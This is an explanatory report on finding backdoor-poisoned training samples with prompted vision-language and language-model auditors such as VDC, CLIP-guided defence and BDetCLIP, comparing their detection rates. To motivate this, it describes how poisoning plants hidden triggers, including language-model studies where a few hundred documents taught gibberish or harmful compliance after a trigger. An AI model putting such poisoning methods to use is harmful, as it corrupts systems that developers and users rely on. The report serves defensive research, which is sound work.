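# Detecting Backdoor-Poisoned Training Samples with Zero-Shot Language-Model Auditors

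## What is a poisoned training sample, and what does zero-shot auditing mean?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters some training examples, a developer trains on them without noticing, and the model learns the behavior they teach. Developers run this risk because they seldom write all their own data. Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, which outsiders can edit, and contractors often supply the smaller sets of questions and answers that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

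The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts poisoning attacks that flip labels to lower a model's overall performance with backdoor attacks, which leave performance on ordinary inputs intact. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be any pattern, phrase or condition the attacker chooses. Ordinary test data contain no triggers, so a backdoored model passes ordinary tests. The training data is therefore an obvious place to look, and researchers have begun to use general-purpose language models and vision-language models (which process images and text together) to search it. These models are given written instructions but no training for the task.

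### How a backdoor enters through the data

The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers took 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to copies of some stop signs, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. A network trained on the originals and the altered copies classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, a difference small enough to miss. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

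Each of those altered photographs is a poisoned sample, a training example that an attacker has added or altered to plant a behaviour in the model trained on it. The model learns the behaviour through ordinary training. Among the stop signs in the training set, the square is the one feature that separates those labelled "stop" from those labelled "speed limit", so the network lowers its training error by detecting the square. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

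A model that writes text has no class label to corrupt, so an attacker corrupts the response instead. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch on web text plus a few documents in which normal prose was followed by a trigger string and then gibberish. The models learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. 250 such documents were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest; 100 documents were not enough. In the largest model's training set, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that follows.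 Each poisoned example contained a harmful request, then the trigger, then a response that complied with the request, while clean examples paired similar requests with refusals.

A trigger can be a feature of ordinary text as well as an odd string. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish concrete triggers, such as an inserted word, from meta-triggers, such as a particular sentence structure. An attacker can also choose which examples to poison by subject, such as all those that discuss politics. Searching such data for a strange phrase will not reveal the poisoning.

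### Right labels, wrong labels and untouched images

The stop sign with a speed-limit label is dirty-label poison because its label does not fit its content. The same is true of a document that breaks off into gibberish. In clean-label poison, the label or response is correct for the content, as judged by a human labeller in Fendley and colleagues' definition, so checking labels against content cannot detect it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* how such a sample can still plant a backdoor. The trigger becomes a dominant feature, which the model comes to associate strongly with the class it appears in. When the attacker later puts the trigger on an image of something else, it pulls the prediction towards that class.

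Xu and colleagues also describe clean-image backdoors, in which the attacker changes only labels and leaves every picture as it was. Despite the name, this is a form of dirty-label poison. An auditor will find no added patch in the training pictures, whatever trigger the attacker later uses. A single clean-image sample looks exactly like an annotator's mistake, and the attack is detectable only from which pictures carry wrong labels across many samples. An auditor could therefore correctly flag the sample as mislabelled without recognising the attack.

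### One sample, a dataset or a model

The problems an auditor can find depend on what it is asked to judge. It may have to decide whether a single sample is poisoned, or whether an attacker has tampered with any part of a dataset. Or it may have no data, only a trained model whose behaviour it can probe.

Judging a single sample and judging a whole dataset are different problems with different evidence. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, poisoned a collection of film reviews by adding a made-up signature to the end of positive reviews and labelling them negative. Read alone, one such review could be a labelling mistake by someone with an unusual user name, but the same signature on hundreds of mislabelled reviews rules out that explanation. An auditor with the whole dataset can use this repetition as evidence,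 but it has to search for it. Even if the auditor correctly concludes that the dataset contains poison, the developer still needs to know which samples to delete. Chen and colleagues wanted their method to determine both whether the data were poisoned and which samples were responsible.

In model poisoning, which Fendley and colleagues distinguish from data poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure itself and hands over a finished model. Inspecting the data would not reveal this, but auditing the trained model might. Even then, the model's output may not show the poisoning. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, found that harmful behaviour planted through fine-tuning did not appear in a model's generated text until more than 7.5% of the examples were poisoned. CANARY examines the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, over unlabelled prompts, and it perfectly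 separated contaminated models from clean ones when 1% of the examples were poisoned. The paper calls the method "zero-label", but it is statistical and involves no general-purpose model following instructions.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In work on language models, "zero-shot" means that the model receives an instruction in ordinary language and no worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, set out this usage. Its one-shot condition adds a single example, and its few-shot condition typically adds 10 to 100. None of these conditions changes the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning, which usually uses thousands of labelled examples or more.

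The same idea applies to images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP converts the picture and a phrase for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors. It then measures the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each phrase's vector, and converts the similarities into probabilities. Because this classifier is defined by the class names alone, CLIP could be tested on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. It reached 76.2% accuracy. According to the paper, computer-vision researchers had usually used "zero-shot learning" more narrowly, to mean recognising categories of object absent from the training data.

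Some research on backdoors still uses "zero-shot" in that older sense, for a detector trained on some attacks and tested on others. Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense*, trained a detector on pictures in which they knew both the trigger and the object. They then tested it on new combinations, such as a yield sign with a patch that had appeared only on stop signs during training. They call this zero-shot generalisation. Although the detector contains CLIP, it was trained for this task on labelled poisoned pictures. *Proactive Adversarial Defense* (2024) similarly tests a detector on unseen attacks, but the triggers themselves are new. After training on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), its detector averaged 77.54% accuracy on one family of unseen triggers in a set of traffic signs.

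For text, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, 2026) trained a classifier to detect prompts containing a trigger, using the internal activations of a model with one backdoor. They then applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. Its scores across six models ranged from 0.601 to 0.807, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detecting prompts that contain a trigger is not quite the same as finding poisoned training samples.

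In this report, a zero-shot auditor is a general-purpose model prompted to detect poisoning without having been trained on labelled clean and poisoned examples. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025), an early example of the approach, tested ChatGPT and Gemini on finding poisoned readings from wearable sensors, first with no examples and then with one or a few. "Zero" refers only to the number of examples. The auditor may still have relevant information, because an operator may describe the suspected attack in the prompt and the model's training data may well have included text about backdoors. The GPT-3 paper left open whether a model learns such a task when prompted or recognises it from training.

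### What earlier detectors needed

Earlier detectors mostly looked for poison in the traces it leaves inside a network, so they had to train a network on the suspect data first. Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training sample, sorts them by label, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits each label's samples into two clusters. Poisoned and clean samples reach the same label for different reasons and so tend to fall apart. The splitting procedure always produces two clusters, poison or no poison, and a further test, such as whether one cluster is suspiciously small, has to settle whether the split means anything. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the same kind of internal representation differently. For each class they subtract the average representation, find the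 direction v along which the samples vary most, and give sample i the score

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²,

where R(xᵢ) is the sample's representation and R̄ the class average. They remove the highest scorers and retrain. The developer must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, because the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. Their analysis guarantees separation when the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages is at least 6σ²/ε, with σ² a limit on the spread within each group and ε the poisoned share. The rarer the poison, the further apart the two groups must lie.

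Researchers still use spectral scores, as in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), but the traces can be faint. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates poisoned from clean samples poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. Many other detectors and defences need data already verified as clean, typically 5% of the training set according to Xu and colleagues. In *VDC* (2023), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared seven earlier detectors and gave five of them a clean subset of 4%. One of these, STRIP, disturbs the input and measures how the network's predictions vary. It caught every poisoned CIFAR-10 image for one type of trigger but only 3.82% of them for another.

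A prompted auditor reads the samples directly, so it does not need a network trained on the suspect data, a set of samples known to be clean, or an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. This makes it attractive to a developer who has just downloaded a dataset of unknown origin, but it can use only what is visible in the samples.

### How to score an auditor

Suppose 10 of the 100 samples in a dataset are poisoned, and an auditor flags 17 samples, 8 of them poisoned and 9 clean.

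| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of poisoned samples that the auditor flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of clean samples that the auditor flags | 9 of 90, or 10% |
| Precision | share of flagged samples that are in fact poisoned | 8 of 17, or 47% |

More than half of the samples this auditor would delete are clean, even though the first two figures look respectable, and precision falls further as poisoned samples become rarer. All three measures are needed. A test on poisoned samples alone measures only the TPR, and an auditor that flagged every sample would have a TPR of 100%.

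Many auditors give each sample a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. The usual summary of these scores is the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one poisoned and one clean sample. If the poisoned sample scores higher in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.90; random scores would give about 0.5. When an auditor answers only yes or no, many pairs tie. Counting each tie as half a correctly ranked pair gives the auditor in the table an AUROC of 0.85.

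The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the trained model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present. For classifiers, Xu and colleagues count only inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's target class, because a correct answer on those would look like a successful attack. ASR measures an auditor only indirectly, after researchers remove the flagged samples, retrain the model and test it with the trigger. A filter with a high TPR can still leave a high ASR. On CIFAR-10 images marked with a visible patch, Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 96.31% with no filtering. A detector that looks for artefacts in the images' frequencies caught 88.98% of the poisoned images, but the ASR after retraining was still 75.71%. Another detector, SCAn, caught 96.49%, and the ASR fell to 0.97%.

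## How can a vision-language model find a poisoned image by checking its label?

Anyone who sees a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can notice the mismatch without having heard of backdoors. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues used this idea to build a zero-shot auditor called Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC). VDC prompts a vision-language model with questions about an image and compares the answers with what the label implies. If too few answers match, VDC removes the sample from the dataset.

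### From a label to a score

VDC prepares its questions from the label alone. Some are general requests for a description, such as "Describe the image briefly", which VDC picks at random from a fixed list. The others are specific to the label. Writing several of these by hand for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be impractical, so Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT, write them. They prompted it for questions whose answer is "yes" if the label is correct. For "flamingo", one question is whether the bird is known for standing on one leg. VDC uses the same set of questions for every image with the same label.

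A vision-language model then answers the questions for each picture. The main experiments used InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023. Label-specific answers are simple to check because a "yes" fits the label and a "no" does not. A free description needs more judgement, so GPT-3.5 checks whether the description and the label refer to the same object.

The score of sample i is the share of its N answers that fit the label:

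sᵢ = (1/N) · Σⱼ 1(eᵢⱼ = true),

where eᵢⱼ is true if the answer to question j fits, and 1(·) equals 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. VDC flags the sample if sᵢ is below 0.5. Zhu and colleagues kept this threshold in all their experiments.

Suppose an attacker adds a small white square to a photograph of a dog and labels it "airplane". An audit with two general questions and four label-specific ones might go as follows.

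| Question | Model's answer | Fits "airplane"? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image briefly. | A brown dog sitting on grass | No |
| Summarize the visual content of the image. | A dog outdoors | No |
| Is the object designed for flying? | No | No |
| Does the object have wings? | Yes (an error) | Yes |
| Does the object have engines? | No | No |
| Does the object carry passengers? | No | No |

One of the six answers fits, so the score is about 0.17, and VDC flags the photograph despite the model's mistake. A second mistake would raise the score to 0.33, which is still low enough to flag it. A third would raise it to exactly 0.5, and the sample would stay in the dataset. VDC tolerates slightly more mistakes on a correctly labelled airplane, which it would remove only if four of the six answers were wrong. The check does not depend on the white square. Even if a description mentioned the square,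 GPT-3.5 would still have to decide whether a picture of a dog fits the label "airplane".

### Results on three image datasets

Zhu and colleagues tested VDC on CIFAR-10, on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100) and on ten ImageNet dog breeds (ImageNet-Dog), which are harder to tell apart. They used two general questions for every dataset, plus six label-specific questions for ImageNet-100 and four for the other two datasets. They tested six attacks, with triggers ranging from a white square in the corner to a warping of the image too slight for people to notice. For every attack, they added the trigger to images from all classes but one and relabeled those images as the remaining class.

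The table compares VDC's averages over the six attacks with those of confusion training, the strongest of the seven earlier detectors on CIFAR-10 at the higher poisoning rate and one of the five that needed a clean subset. Confusion training trains a network on the suspect data while adding more poisoning to it. This breaks the normal association between pictures and labels, so the association between trigger and label stands out.

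| Dataset | Poisoned share | VDC, TPR / FPR | Confusion training, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 99.91% / 2.75% | 97.94% / 0.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 99.85% / 2.72% | 95.51% / 2.05% |
| ImageNet-100 | 9.9% | 99.94% / 1.55% | 80.67% / 0.41% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.99% | 99.90% / 1.55% | 61.21% / 0.49% |
| ImageNet-Dog | 9% | 98.68% / 4.12% | 63.20% / 0.70% |

On CIFAR-10, VDC and confusion training are closer than the first column of results suggests. At the higher poisoning rate, 4,500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. VDC missed about four and confusion training about 93, but VDC also discarded about 1,250 clean images, compared with about 220 for confusion training. When Zhu and colleagues retrained a network on the remaining images, the average ASR fell from 98.00% without filtering to 1.63% after VDC and 1.98% after confusion training. Accuracy on ordinary images was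 about 93% in all three cases. A developer with a trustworthy clean subset would have little reason to prefer VDC on this dataset.

Consistency is the stronger argument for VDC. It caught at least 97.50% of the poisoned images in every attack at the higher poisoning rates, whereas confusion training caught none of the warped images in ImageNet-100 or ImageNet-Dog. VDC's results also barely changed when the poison became ten times rarer, because it scores each image separately, regardless of how many others the attacker has altered. Methods that look for a statistical trace of the whole attack lack this protection. One of them, D-BR, which also needs no clean data, fell from catching 51.09% of the poison in CIFAR-10 to 2.33%.

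### A detector of wrong labels

On each dataset, VDC had the same false positive rate, to two decimal places, for all six attacks. This is expected because VDC asks the same questions about a clean photograph of a ship, and gets the same answers, whatever an attacker has done to other photographs. The false positive rate of SPECTRE, a detector that examines a trained network's internal representations, ranged from 20.28% to 29.11% on CIFAR-10 depending on the attack.

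The true positive rates hardly varied either, and so the six attacks provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. All six moved images into class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10's standard numbering. InstructBLIP therefore had much the same task in each test, which was to tell that a dog, a frog or a truck was not an airplane in a slightly disturbed picture. The results show that none of the six triggers stopped it from recognising the object, but not that VDC can recognise six kinds of attack. One of the six, SIG, was introduced as an attack that leaves labels correct, but Zhu and colleagues changed its labels as they did for the others. The 99.84% that VDC scored on SIG in CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence of how it would perform on the original, clean-label form. Zhu and colleagues state that VDC is unsuitable for clean-label poison.

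If VDC works by detecting wrong labels, it should work just as well without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues tested this by corrupting 40% of the labels and leaving the images unchanged. In one test they replaced each chosen label with a random other class, and in the other with the next class in the list.

| Dataset | Random wrong class, TPR / FPR | Next class in the list, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
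| CIFAR-10 | 98.81% / 2.61% | 99.60% / 2.62% |
| ImageNet-100 | 94.79% / 1.55% | 92.34% / 1.55% |
| ImageNet-Dog | 97.30% / 7.90% | 91.97% / 7.90% |

These results are good, but on ImageNet-100 they are clearly below the 99.94% for poisoned images, probably because the poisoned images all carried a single wrong label, while these errors involved every class, including pairs that look alike. VDC was not always the best method. SimiFeat-R, which compares an image's label with the labels of similar images, caught 99.27% of the random errors in ImageNet-100, but it also flagged 8.22% of the clean images and caught only 69.59% of the next-class errors.

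In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues tested detectors on a version of CIFAR-10 with both poison and random label errors. VDC caught 99.41% of all the bad samples, and confusion training caught 47.26%. The dataset had 4,500 poisoned images and 5,000 random label errors, so a detector that found every poisoned image and ignored every label error would also have scored 47%. Zhu and colleagues read such figures as a failure of methods designed only for poison, but confusion training was probably working almost exactly as intended. After retraining, its average ASR was 12.58%, mostly from a single attack.

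Which behaviour is better depends on what the developer wants. Removing both kinds of error helps a developer who only wants a cleaner dataset. VDC's cleaning of the mixed dataset raised accuracy from 86.19% to 92.24% and cut the average ASR from 97.47% to 2.03%. But VDC's scores don't show whether somebody has attacked the dataset, because it scores both kinds of error alike.

### What the questions and the model contribute

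Zhu and colleagues also tested variations of the method. Detection got worse when they used only general questions or only label-specific ones, and the label-specific questions mattered slightly more. Asking more questions improved the results on ImageNet-100 but took more computation. When they replaced InstructBLIP with Otter, another open vision-language model of the time, VDC still caught more than 96% of the poisoned images for every attack on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the method does not depend on one particular model, although two models of the same generation are limited evidence.

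The published questions suggest why adding more of them helps less than a simple vote-counting argument would predict. Two of the six for "scorpion" ask, in slightly different words, whether the image shows a scorpion, so a model that gets one wrong will very likely get the other wrong too. Other questions have the answer "yes" for many things besides the labeled one. Four of the six for "gorilla" ask whether the animal is a primate, is known for its intelligence, is known for its strength, and is common in forests or jungles. If the image showed a chimpanzee labeled "gorilla", a model that answered all four correctly would say "yes" each time. Even if the other two specific questions and both descriptions counted against the label, the score would be 4/8. That is not below 0.5, so VDC would keep the image even though the model had made no errors.

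For ImageNet-Dog, Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by changing the prompt. They told GPT-3.5 that its questions should tell the breeds apart, and added a general question about the breed and its distinguishing features. The high detection rate on that dataset is therefore partly due to a human decision about which distinctions mattered.

### Naming the class instead of questioning the label

Vision-language models have improved a great deal since InstructBLIP, and most later researchers have both used a better model and changed what they ask it to do. The simplest alternative to VDC's questioning is to have the model name the class itself and flag every image where its answer differs from the label.

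Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, tried this with BLIP, an older relative of InstructBLIP, on satellite photographs in 45 categories and pictures of 37 breeds of cat and dog. They used four attacks and poisoned 10% of the images. BLIP's output conflicted with the labels of 99.7% of the poisoned satellite images and 97.5% of the poisoned pet images, rates similar to VDC's, but it also conflicted with the labels of half of the clean images in each dataset.

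The high true positive rate means very little here. A program that guessed at random among 45 categories would disagree with a wrong label 44 times out of 45, so it would flag 97.8% of the poisoned images, but also 97.8% of the correctly labeled ones. With many classes, almost any classifier will reject almost every wrong label, so the real test is how often it accepts correct ones. BLIP accepted about half. Discarding so many correctly labeled images hurt accuracy when Chen and colleagues used the same check on satellite images with 20% random label errors and trained a new model on the remainder. The new model reached 64.74% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for a model trained on the uncleaned data, so the check did more harm than the wrong labels.

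Their own method, MISF, uses general-purpose models to help train a specialized classifier. ChatGPT writes descriptions of each category, an image generator produces 500 synthetic pictures per class from them, and an ordinary classifier trains on these pictures and a small set of verified clean images. The classifier's training set then repeatedly grows to include suspect images whose labels match its confident predictions. With 10% of the images poisoned, MISF caught 99.7% of the poisoned satellite images with a false positive rate of 3.6%, and 99.5% of the poisoned pet images with a false positive rate of 4.4%. MISF is not a zero-shot auditor, because it trains a detector for the task, but it does not depend heavily on the verified images. When 20% of the satellite images had random label errors, MISF still caught 98.1% of the errors using synthetic pictures alone, and flagged 10.9% of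 the clean images.

Using a stronger model to name the object reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs and compared the answers of five vision-language models with the old and new labels. About half of the photographs showed a single labelled object and had a correct original label. On these, GPT-4o named the right one of 1,000 classes 86.12% of the time and Qwen3-VL, a leading open model, 77.79%. An auditor that flagged every disagreement would have discarded about 14% of these correctly labelled images with GPT-4o and 22% with Qwen3-VL. InstructBLIP, a far weaker model than either, never had a false positive rate above 8% in VDC.

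The datasets differ, so the numbers don't compare the models fairly, but the difference in task partly explains them. To name the class, a model must pick the right one out of 1,000, including very similar classes. VDC only checks whether at least half of the answers are compatible with one given label. Another experiment by Kisel and colleagues shows that the alternatives matter. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the original label from four options 99.62% of the time when the three wrong options were random classes, but 90.66% of the time when they were classes that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one.

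Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, used four vision-language models to look for errors in six standard test sets. Asking a yes/no question about every class takes 100 questions per image when there are 100 classes, so they switched to asking which labels in a list apply. On CIFAR-10, the individual models matched human annotators on 70.4% to 81.8% of images. A weighted vote reached 97.6%, but the improvement can't be credited to the vision-language models alone, because the vote also included two statistical tools for finding label errors and the dataset's original labels, which carried more weight on CIFAR-10 than any of the models. On ImageNet, the vote matched the annotators less often (56.9%) than the best single model did (66.4%). Pang and colleagues suspect that the human annotations were partly at fault, because each annotator could usually check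 only two candidate labels per image.

They also report that the models tended not to answer "none". Shown a porcupine and a list consisting of a reel, a radiator, a sunglass, a car mirror and tusks, Qwen chose the reel. In VDC, a "yes" to any label-specific question supports the label, so a model that generally tends to agree would let poisoned images through. InstructBLIP showed no sign of this on CIFAR-10. Three wrong answers out of six would have been enough to let a poisoned image through, and this happened to fewer than one in a thousand. A developer would have to check whether another model has this tendency before using it.

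### Honest mistakes in real datasets

In the tests of VDC on honest errors, the researchers introduced the errors themselves, and these differ from real ones. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, a 2026 study of model confidence and data cleaning, gives examples from ImageNet such as a digital watch labelled "stopwatch", a notebook computer labelled "desktop", and an agaric with the broader label "mushroom". Many questions written for the wrong label would also have the answer "yes" for the right one.

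Some indirect evidence suggests that VDC misses most errors of this kind. Human annotators in the study by Kisel and colleagues rejected the original label of about 14% of the photographs they examined, while VDC flagged only 1.55% of the ImageNet-100 images whose labels nobody had deliberately changed. The two figures come from different images and partly different classes, but if the ImageNet-100 labels are roughly as faulty, VDC can have found at most about one in nine of the existing mistakes. This is partly an advantage for an audit against poisoning. Attackers in these experiments moved images of every kind into one class, which produced gross errors, and a method that overlooks near misses will not bury those errors under thousands of minor ones.

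It also means that published false positive rates may include real label errors, since an image counted as clean may have a wrong label. When GPT-4o's labels differed from even the new, careful labels on the most difficult photographs, Kisel and colleagues had annotators look again without knowing the source of each label. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. The better the vision-language model, the larger the share of real label errors is likely to be among the clean images it flags.

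### From class labels to captions

Image classifiers learn from a fixed list of class names, but vision-language models train on captions, instructions and answers. Some tools already check labels other than whole-image classes. *AutoVDC* (2025), a separate project despite its name, uses large vision-language models to clean vision datasets. It also describes an earlier tool, ClipGrader, that fine-tuned CLIP to find labelling errors in object detection.

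VDC appears much less effective on poisoned captions than in its original results. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran it on 19 newer combinations of attack and dataset, most of which pair images with free text. On average, VDC removed 46.90% of the poisoned samples and 23.04% of the clean ones. Its average detection rate was still the highest among the three earlier filters they tried. VDC misses poisoned samples partly because many of these attacks keep each image and its text plausible as a pair, so there may be no contradiction to find. False alarms probably rose because a caption can be loose, incomplete or about something only partly visible. It is harder to decide whether a description fits such a caption than whether a description of a dog fits the label "airplane".

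Li and colleagues argue that the underlying weakness is judging pairs one at a time. A few poisoned samples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they are related to one another even when each looks clean. Their method, TraceGuard, uses fixed image and text encoders to look for these relationships, such as an unusual phrase that recurs across dissimilar pictures. On average, it removed 98.44% of the poisoned samples and 5.38% of the clean ones. TraceGuard doesn't use an instruction-following model. It also always selects something to remove, a fault that VDC's per-sample scoring avoids in principle, and it removed between 5% and 10% of the samples in single-source datasets that contained no poison.

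General-purpose models can also look for patterns across a dataset. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) uses off-the-shelf models in two stages to find caption errors that recur whenever a particular visual feature is present, and to describe them in ordinary language. Its benchmark has 420 datasets with 1.7 million natural and medical image–text pairs. The errors come from captioning models, not attackers, but a visible trigger with dirty labels would also cause a wrong description to keep appearing with the same visual feature.

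## Can image-text similarity expose poisoned images?

VDC generates and checks several answers for every image. CLIP is a faster way to test whether a label fits, because it only compares the image's vector with the label's. Researchers have used this comparison to screen training sets and, more often, to check inputs to a deployed model.

### How CLIP turns similarity into a classifier

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vector of a phrase for each class. An image encoder and a text encoder produce these vectors, which CLIP scales to length 1, so their similarity depends only on the angle between them. CLIP's developers trained it on about 400 million captioned images from the internet. For each batch, they compared every image with every caption and adjusted both encoders to make matching pairs more similar and all other pairs less similar.

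If φ(x, tᵢ) is the cosine similarity between an image x and the phrase for class i, CLIP's probability for that class is

p(i | x) = exp(φ(x, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(φ(x, tⱼ)/τ).

CLIP learned the temperature τ in training, and a small τ turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Suppose there are two classes, τ is 0.01, and a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.22 with "airplane". The probability of "airplane" is then about 0.0003.

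Raw similarity is a poor warning sign without this comparison between classes. *BlackMirror* (2026) tested a rule for image generators that flags a picture when its similarity to the prompt falls below a fixed value. For one backdoor with an obvious effect, the similarity fell from 0.292 to 0.198. For a subtler backdoor, it was 0.3190, compared with 0.3206 for a normal picture. The test used generated pictures rather than training images, but a training caption that is wrong in only one detail would be hard to detect for the same reason.

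### Splitting a training set with two scores

CLIP-guided defence (CGD), which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025, screens training data. It gives each sample a score based on CLIP's prediction,

Sᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label in the dataset. This is the cross-entropy, which is close to 0 when CLIP strongly favours the label and large when CLIP gives it a low probability. The dog in the example above would score about 8 with the label "airplane" and almost 0 with the label "dog".

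A correct label gets a low score whether or not the picture contains a trigger, so CGD uses a different test for clean-label poison. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data, and after five passes through the data, CGD computes the same cross-entropy from that classifier's predictions. A trigger is easy to learn, so even this early the classifier is unusually confident about the poisoned samples, which makes a very low score suspicious.

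CGD then ranks the samples by each score. With the default settings, it marks a sample as triggered if its CLIP score is in the highest 10% or its classifier score is in the lowest 10%. It treats a sample as clean if it is in neither the highest 20% by CLIP score nor the lowest 20% by classifier score, and leaves the rest unassigned. The CLIP scoring is zero-shot. The classifier scoring requires training on the suspect data, but it doesn't require labels showing which samples are poisoned.

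Because these shares are fixed, developers can't use CGD to find out whether a dataset contains any poison. It marks between 10% and 20% of the samples even if all of them are clean. When 5% of the images are poisoned, at least half of the marked images must be clean. CGD uses the marked images to repair the classifier instead of deleting them, which would waste the clean ones. It continues training the classifier on the clean group, trains it away from the given labels on the marked group, and pulls its predictions for the marked images towards CLIP's.

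Xu and colleagues tested CGD against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. It cut the average ASR from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised accuracy on ordinary images from 91.7% to 93.2%. Training the suspect classifier took roughly 17 minutes, and splitting the dataset then took about a minute. They also ran CGD with each score alone and measured the remaining ASR.

| Score used | Fixed triggers | Triggers that vary by image | Clean-label | Clean-image |
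|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 0.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% | 3.6% |
| Suspect classifier only | 1.0% | 57.7% | 1.3% | 38.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

CLIP works well when labels are wrong, including in clean-image backdoors, while the suspect classifier handles clean-label attacks. One of these attacks was the original form of SIG; Zhu and colleagues had tested SIG only with changed labels. CGD reduced SIG's attack success rate from 93.9% to 0.0%, mostly because of the classifier's score rather than CLIP.

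These figures also can't be converted into a true positive rate. When Xu and colleagues only continued training on the clean group, without the other parts of the repair, the average ASR was still 86.3%. The final ASR therefore depends heavily on how CGD uses the marked images, and a split that is too inaccurate for deleting images may still be good enough for repair.

### Descriptions that fit and descriptions that don't

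The earlier *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) applies CLIP to a different problem, in which CLIP itself has a backdoor and attackers send it images with triggers. The method uses the poisoned CLIP to screen its own inputs while it is in use.

Detection by image-text similarity relies on a side effect of the attack. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) explains that poisoning teaches the image encoder to move any picture with the trigger towards the attacker's chosen text, whatever else the picture contains. The picture's vector should then carry less information about its actual content, and changing the meaning of a description should have less effect on its similarity to the picture.

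BDetCLIP has GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write two kinds of text for every class. One is a set of sentences about the visible features of the class, such as the colour and fins of a goldfish. The other is a short random sentence unrelated to the class, which BDetCLIP appends to the usual phrase. The result for "goldfish" might be "a photo of a goldfish" followed by a remark about sunlight in a city street. For each image, the method adds up the differences over all classes:

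Ω(x) = Σ_y [φ(x, D_y) − φ(x, R_y)],

where D_y stands for the average vector of the fitting descriptions of class y and R_y for the text with the unrelated sentence. The sum covers every class because the true class of an incoming image is unknown. If Ω is below a threshold, BDetCLIP flags the image.

In their main experiments, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. They then tested their detector, BDetCLIP, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 30% of which contained a trigger. Its AUROC, averaged over four attacks, was 0.964, 0.946 or 0.975, depending on the attacker's target class. TeCo, a detector that distorts each image in many ways and measures how stable the predictions are, scored 0.881 to 0.945. BDetCLIP processed all the images in about three minutes, while TeCo took more than ten hours.

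The wording matters more than these averages show. When the researchers raised the limit on the unrelated sentence from 10 words to 30, the AUROC for one attack fell from 0.887 to 0.644. They think a long irrelevant passage outweighs the class name, so the similarity scores change even for images with triggers.

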